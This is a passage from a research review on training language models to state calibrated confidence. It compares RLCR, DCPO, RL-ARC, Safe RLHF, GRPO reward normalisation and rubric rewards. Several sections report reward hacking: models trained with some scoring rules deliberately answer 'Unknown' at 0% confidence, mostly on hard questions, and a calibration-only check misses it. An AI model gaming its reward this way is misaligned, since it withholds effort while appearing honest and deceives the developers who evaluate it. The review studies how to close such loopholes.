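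## Experiments that put calibration into the reward

Damani and colleagues rewarded honest confidence directly with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyzes what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is the "correct minus squared error" formula from the theory section. It is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

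### What RLCR achieved

The experiments started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions and both in another third, so low confidence was often warranted. For comparison, they trained a second model from the same base with a plain right-or-wrong reward, and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict which of the second model's answers were right.

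| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six unfamiliar tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward are what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was lower by less than a point, which could easily be chance on 1,000 questions. On the unfamiliar tests, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, it halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still large. AUROC also rose, so the model didn't just become less confident about everything. When asked the same question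 repeatedly, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Its confidences in the different answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, as they should, but often added up to more on the unfamiliar tests.

A second version was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Across three mathematics tests, RLCR lowered ECE to 0.10, from 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifier matched this ECE and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR). Adding a warm-up stage, in which the model first imitated another model's written analyses of uncertainty, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on five unfamiliar tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

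RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward for the same analysis. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they instructed the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. So most of the improvement came from the reward. The RLCR reward was still one number per answer, which supports the theoretical argument that a scalar can produce calibration if it contains the right information.

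### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Some rewards for honest confidence have the loophole described in the theory section, where a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more than an honest attempt. Suppose the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. If the reward is one point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, honesty earns on average

$$0.1 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.23$$

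while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. With squared error, the honest attempt earns 0.1² = 0.01, so trying still pays.

To see why the score has to be bounded, let a right answer be worth λ points and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer turns out right or wrong. As the chance of being right rises, an honest model's average reward changes at the rate

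$$\lambda - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big]$$

If this is negative, a worse answer gets a higher reward. For squared error, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for a right answer is enough to prevent this. For the logarithmic score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which is already 2.2 at p = 0.1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

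Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this loophole. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest effort is always a best choice exactly when

$$f'(c) = (1-c)\,w(c), \qquad g'(c) = -c\,w(c), \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

for some function w that is never negative. The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. They also imply that the gap between f and g never shrinks as confidence rises, so the third condition ensures that a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. The function w can be understood as the weight that a benchmark gives to each confidence threshold, as in the averaging over penalties at the end of the previous section. RLCR only just meets the third condition,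 because at zero confidence right and wrong answers both earn nothing.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards to see whether models find the loophole in practice. The second column below shows how low the chance of being right must be for giving up to earn more reward than trying, and the others show accuracy after training.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | Same, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
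|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Squared error only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One point, minus twice the squared error | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| One point, plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| One point, minus squared error (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |

Some of the trained models did game the reward by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This gaming can also be concentrated on hard questions. Doubling the weight of the squared error in the reward cut accuracy by more than half on the hard HotpotQA questions but by only a sixth on the easy ones. A developer who looked only at calibration would miss this, because wrong answers given with a confidence of 0 are perfectly calibrated.

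The thresholds don't fully predict when a model will give up. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on hard BigMath problems hardly changed, although the model solves only a third of them. Tan and colleagues leave this open. They offer a simple fix for the logarithmic score, giving it less weight and keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1. They saw no sign of gaming with a weight of about 0.19.

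Closing the loophole doesn't guarantee good training. A hybrid of the squared and logarithmic scores meets all three conditions, but it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. Rewards with the same optimum also led to different errors. Models trained with a reward that penalised underconfidence more than overconfidence tended to be more overconfident than those trained with the other rewards. Training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, so the penalty for small errors in each direction matters too.

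### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

RLCR did not reduce accuracy in its own paper's experiments, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a combined reward trades accuracy against calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues first looked at ordinary training with verifiable rewards, using Qwen3-8B and the GRPO algorithm. During training, average token confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

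Their evidence that this training makes overconfidence worse is mixed. Across five mathematics tests, the ECE of token confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. To remove this effect, they counted only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition it can't be larger than ECE, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. Both measures fell for stated confidence. The clearest damage was to how well the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, which fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token confidence and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence.

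To explain the supposed trade-off, they prove that for an overconfident model, the direction of training that raises accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. They reason that right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so reinforcing them also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Training raises that accuracy, which narrows the gap between the two. With a squared-error loss, this narrowing is always at least as large as the widening caused by higher confidence, so the conflict disappears.

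The proof doesn't describe RLCR's reward well either. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, the squared-error penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the calibration term also favours right answers when the model is overconfident.

Their own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), doesn't depend on the proof. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The right-or-wrong reward adjusts only the text before the marker, and a second reward adjusts only the confidence after it. The model attempts each problem eight times. For each attempt, the target confidence is halfway between the share of the eight attempts that were right and that attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

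The confidence reward is the negative absolute distance from this target, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is right on 60% of attempts and can't tell which ones. The target is then about 80% for right attempts and 30% for wrong ones, and the model does best by always stating 80%, the more common target. If it is right on 30% of attempts, it does best by stating 15%. The reward therefore pushes stated confidence away from the middle, though less than a plain absolute penalty would.

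Even so, DCPO beat RLCR on both measures over the five tests, with 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139. When Ma and colleagues used the same targets without separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is the best evidence for separating the rewards, but the combined reward in that test used absolute error, so the result doesn't show that RLCR's combination fails for the same reason.

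How much accuracy RLCR lost depends on whether the ordinarily trained model was also asked for a confidence figure. RLCR scored 56.5% when asked for one, while the ordinarily trained model scored 57.4% when asked and 60.4% when not. With both models asked, RLCR therefore lost less than a point overall. It did slightly better on three of the tests and worse on the two AIME sets, where the larger gap, 7 points, is about two of the 30 problems. On the first of two sets of recent programming problems, which Damani and colleagues had not tried, RLCR scored 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for ordinary training.

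In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also trained models with the right-or-wrong reward and with RLCR, as baselines for their own method. The table shows accuracy on the kind of task each model was trained for. The averages for the second and third models in the Ma rows are calculated from the published results on each test.

| Experiment | Tests | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | Difference in points |
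|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 mathematics tests | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 5 mathematics tests | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 5 mathematics tests | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 mathematics tests | 14.1% | 10.6% | −3.5 |
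| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 6 mathematics tests | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 6 mathematics tests | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 mathematics tests | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |

RLCR was less accurate in every row, so the loss of accuracy is probably real, although often small. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the difference ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.1. On unfamiliar tasks, however, RLCR was more accurate than the right-or-wrong reward in the HotpotQA experiment and for two of the three models that Lee and Lee tested.

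It is unclear why the size of the loss varies so much, because the experiments differ in several ways and nobody has varied these one at a time. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, sampled 32 answers per question and, for HotpotQA, gave detailed instructions for analyzing uncertainty. Ma and colleagues mostly started from models that had already been through post-training, sampled eight answers per question and asked only for a number. They also divided the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues did not do.

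Another possible reason is that RLCR rewards a model less for improving on problems it usually fails. If a model honestly reports its chance p of solving a problem, its average reward is p². Raising that chance from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A right-or-wrong reward adds 0.10 in both cases. This fits the losses on AIME and on the programming problems. However, dividing by the standard deviation should offset part of the effect, and Tan and colleagues found losses of only about one or two points on their hardest questions. If this explanation is right, separating the rewards would help because the reasoning would again receive the full right-or-wrong reward.

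### Confidence in the reasoning

The method that Lee and Lee propose, RL-ARC, keeps a single combined reward but asks the model for two confidences, one in its answer (a) and one in its reasoning (r). The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (a - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The aim is for a model to be confident in an answer only when it is also confident in the steps that led to it. Nobody checks the reasoning, so the answer's correctness is still the only outside information in the reward.

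On six unfamiliar tests, Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.16 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 with RLCR. Its accuracy was 47.3% with RL-ARC, 46.0% with RLCR and 47.6% with the right-or-wrong reward. But AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing, so the improvement in ECE came mostly from lower confidence. Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.69 and ECE falling from 0.22 to 0.17.

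The penalty favours understating confidence. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states about 54% confidence. This makes the reward slightly improper, but the understatement can help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

This explains only part of the result, though. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the model can avoid it by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning. The answer confidence that earns the most reward is then the true probability that the answer is correct. Yet this version had the lowest ECE of all, 0.15. Low confidence in the reasoning may have carried over to the answer, even though the reward didn't encourage this.

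### Fine-tuning on known answers

When the correct answers are known, a developer can also correct a model's token confidence without reinforcement learning. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four released models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets and tested them on 2,000 others from the same datasets. They attribute the original overconfidence to preference training, which they say teaches a model to put nearly all of its probability on one of two responses and leads it to do the same with multiple-choice options.

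| Model | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 63.3% → 65.1% |

The method is called calibration-aware fine-tuning, but these results come from ordinary supervised training on the correct letter. An explicit calibration term made little difference, so the researchers left it out. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that supervised training on the right kind of question can repair calibration.

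Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On a fourth dataset not used in training, fine-tuning had a clearly lower ECE for OLMo 2 and Mistral but not for the other two models. When Xiao and colleagues measured calibration over all four answer options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling did better for every model on the datasets used in training.

They also divide models into two regimes, separated by a critical accuracy, the highest a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Training can restore calibration without loss of accuracy below that point, in the "calibratable" regime, but accuracy and calibration conflict above it. To illustrate the second regime, they trained the models on the questions as well as the answers, this time with the calibration term. Tülu 3's accuracy on familiar questions rose to 83.4%, but its ECE was 8.97%. On the new dataset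 it was no more accurate than after the simpler training (79.9% against 80.0%).

The conflict in the second regime is a result of this particular training, not a hard limit, because a model can reach an ECE of zero at any accuracy by giving every chosen answer a confidence equal to that accuracy. It would be more useful to know whether higher accuracy makes it harder for the model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the study doesn't report AUROC, which measures this.

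### When nobody can mark the answer

All of these methods need a known correct answer or an automatic check, which is hard to provide even in mathematics. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checking program could make training unstable. Such errors also affect the confidence the model learns to state. If an answer is right 80% of the time but the checker rejects one in ten right answers, the reward is highest when the model states 72% confidence.

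Most requests to an assistant, such as those for advice, a summary or a plan, have no answer key. If human raters decided which responses were correct, the model would learn to predict their approval, and raters miss many errors in assertive answers. The repairs by Leng and colleagues use preference labels instead of an answer key, so they have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues list partial credit as an open problem because their analysis, like the other methods here, treats each answer as completely right or completely wrong.

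Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to cover longer text by scoring each sentence separately. As Tan and colleagues describe the method, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence, and a logarithmic score compares that confidence with a judgement of whether the sentence is factually correct. The method still requires a reliable judge for every sentence, and it doesn't apply to sentences that are neither true nor false, such as recommendations.

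Scoring sentences also affects what a model writes. Under a logarithmic score alone, a useful claim with a 90% chance of being true gets −0.33 on average, while an obvious truth gets 0, so the model scores higher by leaving the useful claim out. If the developer instead summed RLCR's reward over all the sentences, each obvious truth would add a full point, and the model could raise its total by padding the text with them. With either formula, the developer needs a separate measure of whether the text is worth reading.

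## Experiments with several rewards, limits and written rules

A developer could score honest confidence and usefulness separately instead of combining them in one formula. Researchers have tried training with adjustable weights, with limits on one score while another rises, with rules that a model checks, and with written specifications. They often justify this work by criticizing the scalar reward. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, argues that no single score can capture the trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and brevity without setting hidden priorities. But extra scores help calibration only if one of them measures it and training preserves the information in that score.

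### Weights that users or algorithms can change

In an early case, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained a reward model with ten outputs, including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, lets a user set the trade-off in the prompt. The score of an answer is

$$R = v_1 \times \text{helpfulness} + v_2 \times \text{verbosity}$$

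where the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 60 and 30. With weights of 1 and 0, the long answer wins by 70 to 60. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the short one wins by 30 to 20.

To teach one model to follow many such weightings, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each prompt and weighting, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. They did this for four rounds. The final model achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), but these results were scored by the same reward model that had chosen the training answers. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the two models did about equally well.

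The reward model scored honesty separately, but the researchers averaged that score with the ones for truthfulness, instruction following and helpfulness, and called the result "helpfulness". Users could therefore ask for a shorter answer but not for a more honest one. An answer could also lose 20 points for honesty, gain 20 for following instructions and keep the same score.

More recent methods let an algorithm choose the weights. They look for the Pareto front, the set of results in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three yes-or-no rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their gradient-based method updates the weight of each objective i at every step:

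$$w_i \propto w_i \, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

Here ∇J is the direction of training that most improves an objective, and η and μ control the size of the change. An objective gains weight if the model still has much to learn on it and if improving it also improves the others. The table shows averages over the checkpoints on each Pareto front, for training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

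| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy first | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, efficiency first | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, efficiency first, from another experiment in the same paper | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

The adjusted weights gave much shorter answers than the three fixed settings at the same accuracy. But fixed weights did almost as well in the paper's other main experiment (last row), which used a different learning-rate schedule, so much of the apparent gain could come from training settings. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains for two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers came with lower accuracy.

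Their other method multiplies every reward in a training step by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2, which is larger if the previous step extended the Pareto front. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a shared factor cancels out. If the team used this standard version, the method could hardly have affected their GRPO runs, where the results were indeed mixed.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposed another way to combine objectives. It reached only 36% accuracy in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but they had to rebuild it from the paper because the code wasn't public.

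None of these experiments included calibration as an objective. The gradient-based rule might also preserve calibration poorly, because if improving it conflicted with the other objectives, the product in the formula would shrink or turn negative, and the rule would give calibration less weight.

### A limit in place of a weight

Some requirements are more like limits than preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness (the reward R) and another to score harm (the cost C). It then trains the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a bound.

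A bound needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers and also label each answer safe or unsafe. The cost model learns to give positive costs to unsafe answers and negative costs to safe ones.

Training combines the two scores into

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1 + \lambda}$$

where the multiplier λ sets how much harm counts. If λ is 1, reward and cost count equally, and if it is 3, cost counts three times as much. After each step, the algorithm compares a running average of the cost with the bound and updates the multiplier:

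$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda \, (\text{average cost} - \text{bound})$$

In the third round of training, the bound was −3, the starting multiplier was 1 and the learning rate α was 0.04. The table shows the effect of a single update from that starting point.

| Average cost | Compared with the bound of −3 | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 too high | 1.08 |
| −3 | Exactly at the bound | 1.00 |
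| −5 | 2 below the bound | 0.92 |

The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model is within it, so training can focus on helpfulness again. This automates a task from the theory section, where a developer had to measure averages and tune the gap between two scores by hand.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The algorithm was not solely responsible for the improvement, because before the second and third rounds researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to the training set.

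A comparison with fixed weights is more informative about the algorithm. The team replaced the multiplier with each of seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same optimum, but nobody knows that value in advance. Safe RLHF's practical advantage is that it finds a suitable weight during training.

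The limit applies to the average, so it doesn't make every answer safe. If 90 answers have a cost of −4 and ten have a cost of 6, the average is exactly −3, but one answer in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted a limit on every answer, but standard reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead.

Later work changes the limit or how the model is made to meet it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method doesn't change the model's weights and makes the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. Another motive for change is to reduce computation, since Safe RLHF has to train three models,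 as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out.

A developer could try to protect calibration in the same way. The limit would have to apply to the squared error of the model's stated confidence on questions with known answers. The developer could then reward right answers and require this error to average below, say, 0.15.

The moving multiplier makes this risky. If a right answer earns one point and the multiplier on squared error is λ, an honest answer with a chance p of being right earns on average

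$$p - \lambda\, p(1-p)$$

This is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ. If the model can't meet the limit on hard questions and λ rises to 4, every honest answer with less than a 75% chance of being right earns less than a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The model could then satisfy the limit by giving deliberately wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) avoids this by fixing the weight at 1. A developer who wants an adjustable limit would have to cap the multiplier.

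### How training merges separate rewards

At the moment of the update, all of the methods described so far reduce the scores to one number per answer. Drago and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on learning several objectives from human feedback, including Safe RLHF. The details of this step matter, especially with GRPO, which bases the update for each answer i on

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

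where R is the total reward, R̄ is its average over the group and σ is its standard deviation. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that an answer's separate rewards affect this value only through their weighted sum. An answer with 1 for correctness and 0 for clarity therefore gets the same update as one with 0 and 1, if the weights are equal and the rest of the group is the same.

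Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights that a developer chose. Suppose all the answers in a group are wrong, so they differ only in a calibration score s with weight w. Then

$$A_i = \frac{w s_i - w \bar{s}}{w \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and the weight disappears. A calibration term meant to count for 1% of the reward gets its full effect on every question that the model always fails or always solves.

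*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports what appears to be this problem. The researchers gave language-model agents a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The size of the updates showed no trend across a tenfold range of weights on this reward, and the agents' performance collapsed to 0% or 1% in every run. Because the extra reward concerned the accuracy of the agents' own predictions, adding a calibration term to GRPO may carry a similar risk.

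Rewards on different scales cause a related problem. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward for agreeing with the model's most common answer and one for the model's own certainty. When the researchers added the two before normalising, certainty dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten, leaving the other reward with almost no effect. *CorrGRPO* (2026) likewise finds that rewards with a large scale can dominate GRPO's adjustment. Balancing the two rewards in *Two is better than one* would not protect calibration, because the model would still be rewarded for being certain, whether or not it is right.

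*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within a group of answers, then adds the results. GRPO gives a winning answer the same value whether it beats the other answer in its group on one reward or two, while GDPO gives it twice as much for winning on two, before a final rescaling over the batch. GDPO also avoided a training collapse that occurred with GRPO on mathematics problems.

But normalising correctness and squared error separately could undo RLCR's protection against deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question. Seven are honest attempts with a stated confidence of 50%, and four of these are right. The eighth is deliberately wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%. The table shows the RLCR reward and the total if the two terms are normalised separately and weighted equally.

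| Answer | Correctness minus squared error | Sum of the two normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, right (4 answers) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Honest attempt, wrong (3 answers) | −0.25 | −1.38 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.00 | 1.65 |

Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer scores below the group's average of 0.28, so training discourages it. With separate normalisation, it scores highest because its squared error is unusual within the group. This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it shows that normalising scores separately can do harm. The formula for honest confidence works only if correctness and squared error keep their exact proportions, so a developer should treat them as one reward.

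Rewarding the whole group for its calibration doesn't work with GRPO either. If every answer gets the same bonus when the group's average confidence matches its accuracy, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's average reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses bonuses for diversity and finds the same cancellation in groups of two. In larger groups the diversity bonus has some effect, but dividing by the standard deviation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19. A developer would have to compare groups to reward a property that all the answers in a group share.

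DCPO, the method by Ma and colleagues in the previous section, separates its rewards more fully than these methods do, because its two rewards apply to different words. This is possible because confidence is stated in a separate part of the text, whereas qualities such as tone or honesty run through the whole answer.

### Rules that a model checks

Separate scores can come from written rules instead of human comparisons. For GPT-4, OpenAI added rule-based reward models in 2023. A GPT-4 classifier used a written rubric to sort each answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, a rambling refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. The reward then encouraged refusals of harmful requests and discouraged refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, though that figure reflects all of its safety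 work, not only these rules.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than one reward, and the model's calibration still got worse. The rules OpenAI described covered refusals and harmful content, so they did not protect calibration.

Rubric rewards extend this approach to ordinary requests. A model checks each answer against a list of criteria, sometimes written for that particular prompt, and the points add up to the reward. Dai and colleagues used a similar list to have GPT-4 evaluate their models, though not to train them. Their list has nine aspects of helpfulness, including accurate information, completeness, depth and user engagement. It doesn't include whether an answer's confidence matches its chance of being right.

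Scoring criteria separately can bring large gains on qualities that are easy to check. In a survey, Paunova reports 73.8% accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, when meaning, structure and format were scored separately, compared with 41.2% for standard RLHF. The method is Paunova's own, and the survey gives too little detail to judge whether the comparison was fair.

When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. A classifier learns only whether an answer is safe, whereas the cost model also learned from rankings which of two harmful answers was worse. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, collects evidence that models acting as judges are biased towards longer answers, answers in first position and answers from their own model family.

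A judge needs to know the correct answer to apply a rubric about uncertainty well. If a rubric gives a point to any answer that "admits uncertainty", a judge without the correct answer can only check whether the text contains a hedge, so the model gets the point most reliably by hedging everywhere. A judge with the correct answer can compute the squared error of a stated confidence, which adds the same calibration term to the rubric that RLCR uses.

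### What written specifications ask for

Developers also mention confidence in the documents they publish about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

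This ranking agrees with common sense but doesn't tell a model how sure it must be before it drops the hedge. Two sets of points that both follow it lead to different behaviour:

| | Confident, right | Hedged, right | No answer | Hedged, wrong | Confident, wrong | Best choice with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Confident answer |
| Heavier penalty for confident errors | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Hedged answer |

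With equal steps between the rewards, hedging is never the single best choice. The model should answer confidently when its chance of being right is above 50% and say nothing when it is lower. With the heavier penalty, it should hedge between 50% and 75%. A developer has to choose reward values to train on the ranking, and whether the model learns to hedge depends on those values.

A written principle also has to become a training signal. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise answers and to produce preference labels, as Song describes. When the principle is calibration, these labels can favour high confidence even if the judge knows the truth, as all pairwise comparisons can.

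There is little evidence on whether models follow written requests to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were both very overconfident in the February 2026 results on Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that they don't follow them well. But the test is extremely hard, and nobody can tell how much each model's specification helped without comparing the model to a version trained without it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no published calibration results for recent models from Anthropic or OpenAI, although both companies ask their models to be calibrated.

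In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill, recognising when a model can't responsibly answer a request immediately. They gave four models 91 artificial prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. Of the 364 responses, 13.7% dealt with the difficulty properly and 27.2% did so at least partly. One model gave a precise date although the right date depended on a definition the user hadn't specified. The researchers designed the prompts to expose such failures and call the set a demonstration, not a benchmark, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

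### What separate scores can still offer

Bao and colleagues criticize scalar rewards for flattening conflicting values into one number. They treat "uncertainty blindness" as a separate failure with its own remedies, such as asking for clarification or declining to answer. This distinction is sensible because scoring helpfulness and harm separately helps when the two conflict, but doesn't show whether a model's confidence is justified.

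Researchers working on multiple objectives have rarely studied that question. Paunova defines honesty as calibration and acknowledging uncertainty, but none of the benchmarks named in the survey's table of 14 methods tests calibration. Having an algorithm discover the missing objectives from human choices wouldn't solve the problem either. Drago and colleagues note that even finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of comparisons is computationally intractable in general. And if raters can't see calibration in single answers, their choices contain little information about it for an algorithm to use.

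Defenders of separate scores can reply that no list is complete, but a partial list is still better than a single overall judgement. Dai and colleagues provide evidence for this. Their crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on 61.7% of overall preferences. Training on the overall preferences improved helpfulness but did much less for harmlessness. Separate questions seem to produce more consistent answers, even if training later adds them up.

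Separate scores also show whether a model has improved on one measure while getting worse on another. If a new version's overall reward rises by two points, a developer can't tell whether helpfulness rose by two or whether it rose by five while honesty fell by three. With both scores, the developer can see the drop in honesty and change the weight or the limit without collecting new comparisons. Measuring calibration on questions with known answers would likewise show whether it had gotten worse. Even if the developer continued to train on a single number, they could use that measurement to choose which checkpoint to release.
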